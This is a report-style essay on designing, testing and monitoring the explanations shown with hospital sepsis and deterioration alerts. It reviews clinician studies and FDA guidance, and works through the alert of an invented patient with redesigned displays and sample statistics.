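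The advice in the experiments was also right much more often than ward alerts are. It was right for three-quarters of the X-rays and safe in two-thirds of the sepsis simulations, whereas only one in five of Stanford's alerts was correct, and the share has been lower in other hospitals. Clinicians who have seen many false alerts are likely to be more sceptical than people trying a new tool for an hour. I therefore expect ward staff to over-rely on alerts less than participants over-relied on the advice in these experiments, and to under-rely on them more, except where a protocol requires staff to act on the alert.

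The insulin list and the list of important inputs in the sepsis experiments are the explanations most like an alert's list, because they name recorded measurements that a doctor can check. However, clinicians have to choose a dose anyway, while an alert may draw their attention to a patient who doesn't need it. The results from heatmaps apply less well to alerts, but the Michigan study still provides evidence that hospital clinicians can follow a biased model into error, whatever form the explanation takes.

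In a study by Parikh and colleagues, seeing an algorithm's survival estimates hardly changed how often oncologists recommended palliative care or a discussion of future care. The algorithm gave no reasons, so poor explanations can't account for the result. Guidelines already support both steps for patients with advanced cancer, so a better survival estimate may have given the oncologists no cause to change their plans.

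Intensive-care clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) said they had a low threshold for starting fluids, vasopressors and antibiotics once they suspected sepsis, and thought information from an AI system was unlikely to change this. They saw more of a role for it in decisions that vary between doctors, such as how much fluid to give. By this reasoning, a list of an alert's inputs is more likely to affect whether a doctor suspects sepsis than what the doctor does afterwards.

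A hospital could also hide doubtful predictions instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Withholding predictions that were likely to mislead reduced the harm from this bias overall, but the clinicians missed more patients who had the condition. The Brisbane nurses had also seen colleagues hold back when there was no alert.

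Trials in working hospitals avoid the artificial setting, but those covered by two recent reviews tested the alert and not its explanation. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. A warning in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist together cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a trial at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%.

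Another alert made almost no difference to early treatment. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a trial in which sites switched on a septic-shock alert in random order. The rate of early treatment was 39.0% with the alert and 38.9% without it. The same review reports that Stanford's deterioration alert reduced escalations in care by 10.4 percentage points among patients near the threshold. That alert came with a discussion between nurses and doctors, which may have contributed more to the reduction than the information on the screen.

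A hospital would have to send the same alerts with and without reasons to isolate the effect of showing them. Developers of sepsis models have given little attention to whether the reasons improve decisions. Most of the explanations that Mazza and colleagues reviewed described how a model worked in general, and few of the studies showed how an explanation would change what a clinician did for a particular patient.

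## How to design the explanation for ward use

A nurse or doctor who opens an alert needs to see quickly why it came and what to check at the bedside. The designer has to choose what to show, to whom, in what form, and when and where on the screen. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from clinicians who looked at prototypes or described what they wanted, so it is better evidence of what clinicians prefer than of how an explanation affects their decisions.

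*Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, an October 2026 field study in a cardiothoracic intensive care unit, concludes that staff are unlikely to use a risk indicator unless it predicts something they couldn't easily have predicted themselves. Designers can apply the same test to each line of an explanation. A line such as "Age 71" takes time to read, and the patient's nurse already knows it.

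### What to show

Clinicians often ask to see trends. For *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues interviewed six nurses and nine prescribers at the University of Pennsylvania Health System about the sepsis alert they would want. The participants cared more about the direction of a patient's temperature, pulse and laboratory results than about any single value, and one nurse wanted to know how new an abnormality was. More recently, Butler and colleagues recommended adding trends to displays of deterioration scores.

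A trend line has to go back far enough to show how the patient has changed. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine*, a 2020 review, describes a display for intensive-care nurses that plotted the previous eight hours of each vital sign, with a grey band for the normal range. Eight hours is probably too short for a ward where nurses take observations every four hours. Suppose the invented patient's respiratory rate was 18 yesterday evening, 23 at 8 a.m. and 24 at noon. A line that began at 4 a.m. might look almost flat, but a 24-hour line would show that her breathing got faster overnight.

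Designers can also plot the risk estimate itself, but that line is harder to interpret. If the patient's pulse was 96 yesterday evening and her other inputs were the same as at 8 a.m., her estimated risk would have been about 6% then, followed by 12% at 8 a.m. and 22% at noon. The line would look like steady deterioration, although most of the rise since 8 a.m. came from the lactate order and the extra nursing notes.

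For the same reason, the list of inputs should separate physiology from care activity. In a mixed list, readers have to notice for themselves that a lactate order isn't a symptom. Leaving care activity out would hide the inputs that took this patient over the threshold. If care activity has its own heading, such as "Staff activity", her doctor can recognise their own order and discount it, and a colleague who hasn't seen her can learn that the team is worried. However, some doctors may learn to skip the heading, even when extra notes reflect a nurse's real concern. This grouping is meant to address the doubts CONCERN's users had about such inputs, and it still needs testing.

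The clinicians Butler and colleagues interviewed also asked how old the data were. The display can show this by printing the time beside each reading, which takes little space. If a nurse last took the invented patient's temperature at 8 a.m., the noon estimate depends on a four-hour-old reading, and anyone who sees the time can take the temperature again. The display should also mark any value the software filled in without a measurement. A warning about old data is harder to design, because a four-hour-old pulse may be out of date while yesterday's kidney function result is still useful.

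A patient's usual readings also give context. One clinician in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* asked whether the record could stop a sepsis alert once staff had noted that a patient's blood pressure was always low or pulse always fast. This would prevent some needless interruptions, but it could silence a warning that had another cause. If the invented patient's pulse were always fast, for example, nobody would get an alert about her breathing. Sending the alert and showing her usual pulse next to the current one is safer. Staff would then have to keep her usual pulse up to date, because a wrong figure could falsely reassure them.

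An explanation can also include important facts that the model doesn't have. Clinicians asked Butler and colleagues what the model "knows", and those in the Pennsylvania interviews listed facts they would consider themselves, such as cancer, drugs that suppress the immune system and whether the patient came from a nursing home. No alert can list everything a model leaves out, and staff soon stop reading a standard disclaimer. A single line could give the one or two missing facts most likely to change this patient's care. After bowel surgery, these might be the abdominal findings and the lactate result. The main drawback is that somebody has to write and maintain these lines for different kinds of patient.

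Uncertainty is harder to show briefly. A risk of 22% expresses uncertainty about what will happen to the patient, but the estimate itself may also change when a missing result arrives. Suppose a normal lactate would subtract 0.3 from her log-odds and a raised one would add 0.8. Her risk would then be 17% or 38%. That range could help a doctor decide how urgently to chase the result, but three percentages are harder to take in than one, so the range belongs on a detail screen.

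Many of the Pennsylvania clinicians wanted the main estimate as a number in a plain sentence, such as an 80% chance of septic shock in the next 24 hours. A hospital should check the model's calibration before it prints such a sentence, because clear wording makes a wrong estimate more convincing.

### Suggesting the next check

Clinicians also complain about alerts that don't help them decide what to do. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2024), Zhang, Yu and colleagues interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used Epic's sepsis model. All six had come to ignore it. They said its warnings were late, often wrong and hard to interpret, and most didn't know what to do next when they saw a high or low score. An emergency physician said anyone who relied on it would usually be three to four hours behind the staff's own diagnoses. Some alerts came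 after treatment had started, but hospital policy still required clinicians to respond.

Zhang and colleagues think the main problem was the role the designers gave the Epic model. Clinicians think of possible causes and order tests before they decide, but the model offered an answer only at the last step, which could feel like a challenge to their expertise. One interviewee said that a risk score of 10% or 90% might not change their decision, but a simple prompt to think about sepsis would make them consider it.

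The researchers built a prototype called SepsisLab to help with the earlier steps. It plots the patient's past risk and a forecast for the next few hours, with a shaded band for uncertainty. It also lists the five missing laboratory tests that would do most to make the prediction more certain. To rank them, the software draws 500 plausible results for each test. For each result, it fills in the other missing values many times and measures how widely the predictions spread. The expected benefit of test i is

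U − Uᵢ

where U is the current spread (the standard deviation of the predictions) and Uᵢ is the average spread over the 500 results. A clinician can click on a test to see how its result might change the forecast before ordering it.

On past patients' records, the model's AUROC was 0.79 with every laboratory result hidden, 0.89 after the software had requested 9.6% of the results, and 0.90 with all of them. So a small, well-chosen share of the results provided nearly all the improvement. But the records contain results only for tests that clinicians had ordered, so the experiment can't show how well the software would choose among tests they hadn't ordered.

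The same six clinicians then tried the prototype with the records of ten patients, and all of them liked the test suggestions. This is weak evidence, because they were reviewing a design based on their own complaints, and nobody measured whether it improved their decisions. One physician wanted proof that the forecasts matched what later happened to patients. Another warned against showing too much at once and suggested revealing the information in steps.

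A test that makes the model more certain may do little for the patient. Suggesting tests can also distort the estimates of a model that uses test orders as inputs. If an alert had prompted the invented patient's lactate order, her next estimate would have risen without any change in her condition. A system that suggests tests should therefore use their results as inputs, but not the orders.

Bedside checks mostly avoid these problems. An alert could suggest that the nurse count the patient's breaths again and take her temperature, and that the doctor examine her abdomen. These checks also follow Blythe and colleagues' recommendation to avoid suggesting a diagnosis too early. The clinicians they interviewed were wary of too many protocols and wanted tools that supported critical thinking, so staff should be free to replace the suggested checks with better ones.

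### How many reasons, and in what form

The July 2026 study by Brown and colleagues is the most direct comparison of explanations for deterioration alerts. Its 39 participants, from two American academic medical centres, included 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who gave no role. The model resembled a version of eCART, the score that outperformed Epic's index at Yale. The researchers took five real records from the top 5% of risk and altered some readings to raise the risk further.

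For each case, participants learned that the model had rated the patient as high risk, looked at a table of readings, and ranked the five inputs they considered most important. They then saw a ranked list of contributions, a counterfactual and a rule, in random order. After each one, they could change their ranking. They also rated their agreement with three statements about the explanation, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

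| Average result | Ranked list | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of changes to the participant's ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The ranked list did best on all four measures, by small but statistically significant margins. For trust, the list led by about a fifth of a point after adjustment, and all three averages were between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". When participants rated each type again at the end, the list's lead was significant only for how much the explanation influenced which inputs they thought important. The preference was clearer in their written comments, where 15 of the 24 about the list were positive, compared with 4 of 23 for counterfactuals and 5 of 25 for rules.

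The list also showed more inputs, averaging 5.6 compared with 3.8 for the counterfactuals and rules. It included the five largest contributions plus any other inputs that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule. This difference may partly explain why participants changed their rankings more after seeing the list.

Most participants (30 of 39, 77%) wanted to see only the top few inputs with their contributions, and 32 of 38 preferred a short rule to a full one. Eighteen (46%) wanted several types of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals, despite the mostly negative comments about them. Brown and colleagues recommend a ranked list as the main explanation, supplemented by other types. Since more than half of the participants didn't ask for several types, the display should probably hide the others until a user asks for them.

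These results can't show whether explanations help clinicians reject a false alert. Every case was high risk, and the participants knew it, so an explanation that made all alerts more convincing would have scored well. Participants reported their own trust and understanding, but the study didn't test whether they made better decisions. Another 23 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and they may have been less interested in explanations than those who finished.

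*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports similar preferences among 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany, who compared three explanations of one prediction of worsening heart failure. Most preferred a SHAP chart, which shows how much each factor contributed to the prediction. They found rules too superficial. They valued counterfactuals for suggesting possible actions, but a counterfactual needs careful limits before anyone uses it to choose treatment. The researchers recommend a quick overview with more detail on request.

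Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a layered display with 16 kidney and pregnancy specialists. It plotted the patient's risk over time, listed influential inputs and included a written recommendation from a language model. Clinicians could click an input to see its trend. With the display, they found the work less demanding and were more confident, but they were about as accurate as without it. The tasks involved long-term follow-up, whereas ward staff responding to a new alert may have less time to explore the detail.

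A short list can also mislead, because the many small contributions it omits can add up to more than the largest one it shows. A line for "all other inputs together" would show their total without listing each one. The contributions are hard to read as numbers, since few clinicians will know what +0.7 on the log-odds scale means. Bars, or the order of the items, can show which inputs mattered most. Participants in the 2026 survey preferred to see contribution values, but they chose between a short and a long list that both included the values, so the survey didn't test a list without them.

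The wording matters as much as the number of items. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing*, a usability study from July 2026, tested an alert about children's sore throats on four small groups in turn. The first group said the guidance was unclear, so the designers added reasons and clearer options. The second group found the new text too wordy, so the designers shortened it. Average task time fell from 86 seconds in the first group to 65 in the last, and satisfaction rose from 2.3 to 4.0. With only 12 participants, some of this improvement may be chance, but the study shows that designers can easily make an alert too wordy when they add missing reasons.

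### Who should see which information

Designers can show everyone the same explanation or tailor it to each role. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical Deterioration Prevention with AI* (2023) argues that a common display of each measurement's contribution can help staff form a shared understanding of the risk. A nurse and a doctor who see different reasons for an alert may struggle to discuss it.

There is also a case for tailoring explanations to the user's role. In Brown and colleagues' study, physicians' average rating of the importance of explanations rose from 1.5 to 1.9 after they had used them, while nurses' stayed at 1.0. The researchers suggest that nurses follow protocols more often, so an explanation is less likely to change what they do. Blythe and colleagues recommend fitting the output to the user's tasks. A display could show everyone the same facts but suggest different checks to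 nurses and doctors.

Zhu and colleagues found that senior clinicians explored the data more and used them to challenge the model's reasoning, while juniors used the display to organise their own analysis. A display that gives more detail on request suits both groups without separate versions. Letting users switch off parts of the explanation is riskier, because a doctor annoyed by the staff-activity heading could hide the line showing that an alert came from their own order.

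The Pennsylvania interviews suggest sending alerts to clinicians who have less direct knowledge of the patient or the disease. Participants thought sepsis alerts would help most on units where sepsis is uncommon. A nurse pointed out that night-time prescribers may never see the patient unless a nurse calls them. These prescribers would benefit most from seeing trends and the patient's usual readings, because they don't know how the patient looked that morning. All 15 participants had less than ten years of inpatient experience, so more senior staff may want something different.

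### When and where it should appear

Most of the clinicians Silvestri and colleagues interviewed disliked alerts that block the screen until somebody responds. One prescriber admitted clicking "no suspected sepsis" just to get back to work. The clinicians preferred a flag or notice they could open when convenient, but these quieter alerts are easy to miss. For deterioration alerts, a reasonable compromise is a flag in the patient's record and a phone message to the patient's nurse.

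Other options suit less urgent alerts. Clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* suggested grouping alerts so they could deal with several at once, or sending them in the afternoon when doctors write their notes. A warning about the next 24 hours shouldn't be delayed in either way.

The system needs a separate rule for repeated alerts. One Epic user interviewed by Zhang and colleagues thought that silencing the sepsis alert stopped it for only 15 or 30 minutes. A Pennsylvania nurse wanted to acknowledge an alert once, give a reason and then not see it for a while. A fixed silent period can hide a real change in the patient, so the system could instead stay quiet until a vital sign worsens or an important result arrives. The new alert should show that finding first, so that staff can see why the alert has come back.

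The main reasons for an alert should be visible as soon as somebody opens it. The Epic sepsis model in the 2024 interviews showed each input's contribution as a percentage, but so deep in the interface that only one of the six clinicians knew about it. Another looked only at the colour of the score. Zhang and colleagues caution that users might overlook the percentages even on the first screen, because the record already contains so many numbers. Designers therefore need to shorten the list as well as move it forward.

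For the exact location, the Pennsylvania clinicians suggested the patient's summary page, the section for chart advisories, or a flag beside the abnormal result. Butler and colleagues found that clinicians valued consistency with how they usually see information, and *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* notes that complete redesigns of patient monitors can meet resistance. An explanation beside the usual vital-signs chart will probably require less training than a separate dashboard, but it has less room for detail.

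### What regulators ask of explanations

In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets the four criteria for this exemption. It is non-binding guidance, and the FDA still listed it as final in September. The fourth criterion is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. To meet it, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

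- the purpose of the software and its intended users and patients
- the inputs, how staff should obtain them, and the data quality required
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data and study results
- relevant information about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values

The guidance also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the information that matters most for the decision first and making more detail available. Clinicians have preferred a similar format, a short list with detail on request.

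Even an excellent explanation wouldn't exempt a sepsis alert from FDA device regulation. The FDA thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a time-critical recommendation, and that urgency makes automation bias worse. Its examples of regulated devices include software that detects sepsis and alerts staff, and software that looks for deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings. It also regulates a tool that predicts cardiovascular events within 24 hours, but doesn't intend to enforce device rules for a similar tool without that short time limit. The invented patient's alert would therefore probably count as a device.

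The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has moved the time-critical limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach. The agency still hasn't defined "time-critical", so developers of slower warnings can't be sure whether the limit applies to them.

The FDA's four recommendations are a useful checklist for hospitals, particularly the advice on missing and unexpected values, but they describe how software can stay outside device regulation and don't set requirements for a regulated sepsis alert. The EU's AI Act does set binding requirements, according to *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. High-risk systems, which often include clinical ones, must provide transparency and human oversight so that users can interpret the output correctly and intervene.

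### Rewriting the invented patient's alert

Suppose the hospital's first version was a pop-up with the model's complete list:

> **HIGH RISK OF DETERIORATION: 22**
>
> Respiratory rate +0.7; heart rate +0.5; lactate test ordered +0.4; nursing notes +0.3; age +0.1; temperature −0.1
>
> Acknowledge to continue

The new version appears as a flag in her record, and her nurse also gets a phone message:

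> **About 22 in 100 patients with similar records die or move to intensive care within 24 hours.**
>
> **Her measurements**
>
> Breathing: 24 a minute at noon (23 at 8 a.m., 18 yesterday evening)
>
> Pulse: 112 at noon (112 at 8 a.m., 96 yesterday evening; usually 78)
>
> **Staff activity**
>
> Lactate test ordered and extra nursing notes written. These caused most of the rise in her estimate since 8 a.m.
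>
> **Not included**
>
> Lactate result (pending) and findings in her abdomen
>
> **Suggested checks**
>
> Nurse: count her breaths again, take her temperature (last taken at 8 a.m.) and ask about pain
>
> Doctor: examine her abdomen and look for the lactate result
>
> *More detail*

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| A sentence replaces "22" | Staff could mistake the number for points, and the old alert didn't give the event or the period |
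| Vital signs have times and earlier readings | The doctor can see that her breathing and pulse changed overnight, and the nurse can see which readings to repeat |
| Her usual pulse appears | A pulse of 112 is clearly new for her |
| Staff activity has its own heading | The doctor can avoid treating their own lactate order as fresh evidence |
| Two missing facts appear | Either could change her care, and neither is in the estimate |
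| Contributions and minor inputs move to the detail screen | Log-odds are hard to interpret, and the effects of her age and temperature cancel out |
| Nurse and doctor have different checks | Each can act on the alert without a suggested diagnosis |
| A flag and a message replace the pop-up | The nurse learns about the alert promptly, but it doesn't block anyone's work |

The detail screen would show the full list of contributions, 24-hour charts, the possible effect of the lactate result, and a plain account of how the hospital tested the model.

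The new alert is much longer than the old one, and some staff may find it too wordy, as the second group did with the antibiotic alert. If the hospital has to shorten it, the 8 a.m. readings could move to the detail screen, because yesterday evening's values already show the overnight change. The staff-activity line should stay, because without it the doctor who ordered the lactate test at 11 a.m. could take the noon alert as independent confirmation that the patient is getting worse.

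## How to test the explanation and learn from dismissed alerts

A hospital can do much of its testing before ward staff see live alerts. It can check whether the inputs listed as influential actually influence the model's output, and whether clinicians make better decisions in simulated cases when they see the list. After launch, the alerts that staff dismiss are the most useful evidence, if the hospital finds out what happened to those patients.

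### Checking the list against the model

The usual first step is a silent trial, in which the software scores real patients but the staff treating them don't see the results. UC San Diego ran one for COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates an emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next four hours. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that a team of physicians reviewed COMPOSER's output in real time and that the developers adjusted the algorithm in response.

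The hospital can also use the alerts from a silent trial to test whether the explanation is faithful. For each alert, an analyst replaces the three highest-ranked inputs with reference values and records how far the estimate falls, then does the same with three inputs picked at random. Replacing the highest-ranked inputs should usually cause a much larger fall, but some widely used explanation methods have failed this test.

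Replacing inputs one at a time can miss important ones. If either of two inputs is enough to trigger an alert, replacing only one doesn't stop it, so both look unimportant. The invented patient's alert, for instance, needed only one of her two care-activity inputs. An analyst should test pairs as well. A model with 55 inputs has 1,485 pairs, which is too many to test for a live display but manageable before launch.

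### Asking clinicians for their reasons first

The next check is whether the model's list of reasons resembles the reasons clinicians give for the same patient. Clinicians have to give theirs before they see the model's, because a plausible list can easily persuade them that they would have thought of everything on it.

Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, did this with a model that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, in the first ten minutes of a trauma patient's hospital care. To build the explanation, the software removes each finding in turn and measures how far the prediction moves, using the Hellinger distance:

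D = (1/√2) × √[ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ]

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i with all the findings, and qᵢ is its probability with one finding removed. The measure gives more weight to a change from 90% to 91% than to one from 50% to 51%. The software then lowers its cut-off until at least half of the patient's findings are on the list, and separates those that support the prediction from those that don't.

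Sixteen clinicians each read ten real cases. For every case, they gave their impression of the patient, ranked the available information by importance and wrote down what they would do next. They then answered the same questions after seeing the model's prediction, which came with an explanation in half of the cases. The researchers matched the two sets of cases for complexity and the two groups of clinicians for expertise.

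The similarity score is the share of a clinician's important findings that also appear in the explanation. For example, a clinician might name a long bone fracture, an unstable pelvis, an abdominal ultrasound result and the lactate level, while the explanation lists the unstable pelvis, the lactate level and the level of consciousness. Two of the clinician's four findings are in the explanation, so the score is 50%. Kyrimi and colleagues counted a score of 50% or more as similar, and 71% of the 160 responses met that standard.

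This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score doesn't penalise extra items. A list of every finding would always get 100%, and even a random list can do well if it is long enough. If a case has 12 findings and the clinician names four, a random list of six would include at least two of those four 73% of the time. If the clinician names three, it would include at least two of them 50% of the time. The researchers tested whether more than half of the responses were similar, but they didn't compare the explanation with random lists of the same length.

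A hospital that adopts the method should add that comparison and calculate a second score, the share of the list's items that the clinician also named. In the example above, this score would be two out of three.

The items that don't match are more useful than either score. Suppose the doctor names the invented patient's breathing, pulse and tender abdomen, while the model lists her breathing, pulse, lactate order and nursing notes. The model has no input for the abdomen, which is why the redesigned alert lists that finding as not included. The lactate order and the notes show that the model depends partly on what staff have already done. If the doctor names something the model uses but ranked near the bottom, someone should check whether the reading was missing or out of date.

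Explanations made no detectable difference to the clinicians' trust in the coagulopathy model, and their planned actions stayed the same. Clinicians who saw the explanation rated coagulopathy as more likely than those who saw only the prediction, but only when the patient had it. Kyrimi and colleagues used only cases that the model got right, so this greater suspicion could only help, but the same effect would do harm with a false alert.

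The open-ended comments revealed problems that the scores did not. One clinician asked whether a lactate of 4.5 would count against coagulopathy and 4.6 in favour of it. Others thought the most detailed level of the explanation was too wordy.

### How a plausible list can hide a faulty model

A hospital that chooses an explanation method by how closely it matches clinicians' reasoning will probably pick one that leaves out the invented patient's lactate order and nursing notes. The model will still send alerts because doctors have ordered tests, but the screen won't show this.

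The same thing happens more gradually if developers keep revising the list until clinicians stop objecting. Each revision removes a clue that the model has learned something odd. The hospital should therefore reject unfaithful explanations before asking clinicians about the rest. If a faithful list looks wrong to clinicians, the developers should investigate the model before they change the list.

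Even a faithful list doesn't show how much a model depends on staff having already noticed the problem. To test this, Yang and colleagues propose having reviewers read old records as they stood at successive times, without seeing the model's output or what happened later, and judge each time whether the patient had departed from the expected recovery. The hospital would then compare their answers with when the alert fired and when staff first acted.

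Suppose the reviewers saw no departure in the invented patient's 6 a.m. record but did see one at 10 a.m. Her doctor ordered the lactate at 11 a.m. and the alert came at noon, so even if the alert was correct, it came after the team had begun to respond. An alert at 10.30 a.m. would have been much better evidence that the model could detect the problem before staff acted on it. This kind of review is slow, so Yang and colleagues suggest limiting it to a sample chosen in advance.

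### Putting false alerts into the simulation

Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, reviewed 82 studies in which people assessed explanations from working AI models. They note that most research on evaluating explanations focuses on users' understanding, trust and performance, with little guidance on which of these matters in which setting. Of 274 healthcare papers they examined closely during screening, 84 had no evaluation with users, and another 39 did not assess the explanation itself.

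Performance is the most relevant of the three measures for a ward. But a hospital should report it separately for true and false alerts, because an overall average can hide a rise in needless responses.

It should also make false alerts as common in the simulation as they are on the ward. If one alert in five is correct, a set of 20 cases would have 4 true alerts and 16 false ones. The false ones should include different kinds of error:

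- accurate readings with a harmless cause, such as fast breathing due to pain
- an old or mistyped reading
- a test that the doctor ordered as routine
- a list whose items have been shuffled

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded studies with simulated AI because real systems have limits that a simulation may lack. A hospital still needs some artificial errors, since a small set of real cases may not contain the mistakes it most wants to test.

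Half of the clinicians should see the list with one set of cases, and the other half should see it with the other set, as in the coagulopathy study. With 25 clinicians and 16 false alerts each, there would be 200 judgements with the list and 200 without. That is enough to detect a large effect, such as a rise from 50% to 64% in the share of false alerts that clinicians reject, but it would probably miss a rise to 55%. A local simulation is therefore better for finding serious faults than for proving a modest benefit.

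### Recording why staff dismiss an alert

After launch, the alert should include a prompt for a reason that takes one tap to answer. COMPOSER's alert gave nurses three options: no infection suspected, sepsis treatment or tests already in progress, and notifying the doctor immediately. Nurses left without choosing in only 5.9% of cases, and more than half of the responses were to notify the doctor. The system sent about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, so a hospital with many more alerts should expect less cooperation.

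Among patients with sepsis, those whose nurse chose "no infection suspected" waited longer for antibiotics. For an 80-year-old man with typical scores, Boussina and colleagues estimated a wait of 14.5 hours from arrival, compared with 7.7 hours if the nurse chose to notify the doctor. Some of the gap was probably because sepsis was less obvious in the first group. But choosing "no infection suspected" also silenced the alert for eight hours, so a wrong answer could delay the next warning.

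A deterioration alert needs slightly different options, such as "normal for this patient", "looks well", "already being treated" and "reading wrong or out of date". Clinicians in a hurry will sometimes pick the nearest option, so someone has to check a sample of the answers against the patients' records.

### Following up a sample

Suppose staff at the invented patient's hospital dismiss 600 alerts in three months, recording the reason as "normal for this patient" for 200 and "looks well" for 400. Reviewers pick 50 at random from each group and check whether the patient died or moved to intensive care within 24 hours. The model's average risk estimate is 20% in both samples, so it predicts ten deteriorations in each.

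| Reason for dismissal | Reviewed | Predicted to deteriorate | Deteriorated | Rate, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal for this patient | 50 | 10 | 1 | 2% (under 0.1% to 11%) |
| Looks well | 50 | 10 | 7 | 14% (6% to 27%) |

The intervals overlap. If the two reasons were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The difference is worth investigating, but the hospital hasn't shown that one reason is safer than the other.

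Comparing each group with the model's prediction is more informative. If the patients dismissed as normal had a 20% risk, only about 1 in 5,000 samples of this size would have one deterioration or none. Almost certainly, either the model overestimated their risk or their care prevented most of the deteriorations. If the model's estimates were right for the patients who looked well, seven deteriorations or fewer would occur 19% of the time, so the staff's impression of these patients may have added little to those estimates.

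For patients whose usual readings are abnormal, the developers could add the difference between the current and usual reading as an input and retest the model. The result also supports displaying the usual reading next to the current one. The hospital shouldn't suppress these alerts automatically, because the true rate of deterioration could be as high as 11%. If another 100 reviews found only one more deterioration, the upper limit would fall to about 5%. Training can focus on confirming that a reading is usual for the patient, since a nurse who has just come on shift may be guessing.

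The "looks well" result gives no reason to make the model less sensitive. Reviewers should read the records of the seven patients who deteriorated to see what staff could have noticed. If the patients were breathing fast and nobody recounted their breathing rate, staff need training to repeat the vital signs before they dismiss an alert. If the important change was on the detail screen, the designers should move it to the front screen. Some of the seven may have had no detectable warning sign. The other 43 of the 50 patients didn't deteriorate, so the result supports a quick second check but not treatment for everyone who looks well.

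The hospital also can't estimate the total from the combined figure of 8 in 100. That would give 48 deteriorations among the 600, but "looks well" was the more common reason, so its rate should count for more. Applying each group's own rate gives 56 deteriorations in the "looks well" group and 4 in the other, or 60 in all. The 56 is very uncertain, since the sample is consistent with anything from about 23 to 107.

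Reviewers should record what staff did after each dismissed alert, including any closer monitoring, and decide whether any move to intensive care was a late rescue or a sensible early precaution. They should also review some accepted alerts and some patients who had no alert, because they can't tell from dismissed alerts alone how many patients the system missed.

### Feedback, and changes in the record

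Nurses at UC San Diego received frequent feedback and education on COMPOSER while the hospitals introduced it. Feedback on dismissed alerts should cover correct dismissals as well as mistakes. If the invented hospital told staff only about the seven patients who deteriorated, they might start accepting every alert. If it disciplined staff over the reasons they gave, they would learn to choose the safest answer, such as "notified the doctor", even when they hadn't done so.

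Good early results may also fade. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, warn that the study lasted only five months after launch and that staff may have responded so well to COMPOSER because they knew researchers were watching.

Changes in documentation can alter the alerts even when the patients are the same. Suppose a new policy requires nurses to write extra notes about everyone, and the model adds 0.3 to each patient's log-odds as a result. A patient with an estimate of 12% would rise to about 16% and cross the 15% alert threshold without being any sicker. The explanation would accurately list frequent notes as a reason for the alert.

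UC San Diego's team tracks the median of every COMPOSER input and checks whether it stays within set limits. It also measures sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks, and has agreed in advance how far performance can fall before the developers retrain the model. The median would reveal a new policy that affects everyone, but it could miss a few nurses who write more to raise the score, as some of CONCERN's users tried to do. To detect this, the hospital would need to look at each unit separately and at the patients with the most entries.

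An alert could also raise the next estimate if a nurse's response to it counts as a new note, so the developers should exclude these entries. When a patient recovers because an alert brought early treatment, the alert may look false in the records. Positive predictive value can therefore fall because the system is working, and a model retrained on these records could rate such patients as low-risk.

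### What outcome studies show

Deployed systems have produced some encouraging results, and the randomised trial of CONCERN, which Columbia published in April 2025, has the strongest design. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the death rate was 0.55% on units with the system and 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for about every 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center reports that the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower with the system, but patients were roughly 25% more likely to move to intensive care. The trial left out transplant and oncology units, according to CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, so its results may not apply to patients whose readings are often abnormal.

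CU Anschutz attributes the extra transfers to staff acting sooner, which is plausible because fewer patients died. But in their 2021 protocol, Rossetti and colleagues listed unanticipated transfers among the bad outcomes they hoped to reduce, so this favourable interpretation came after the result.

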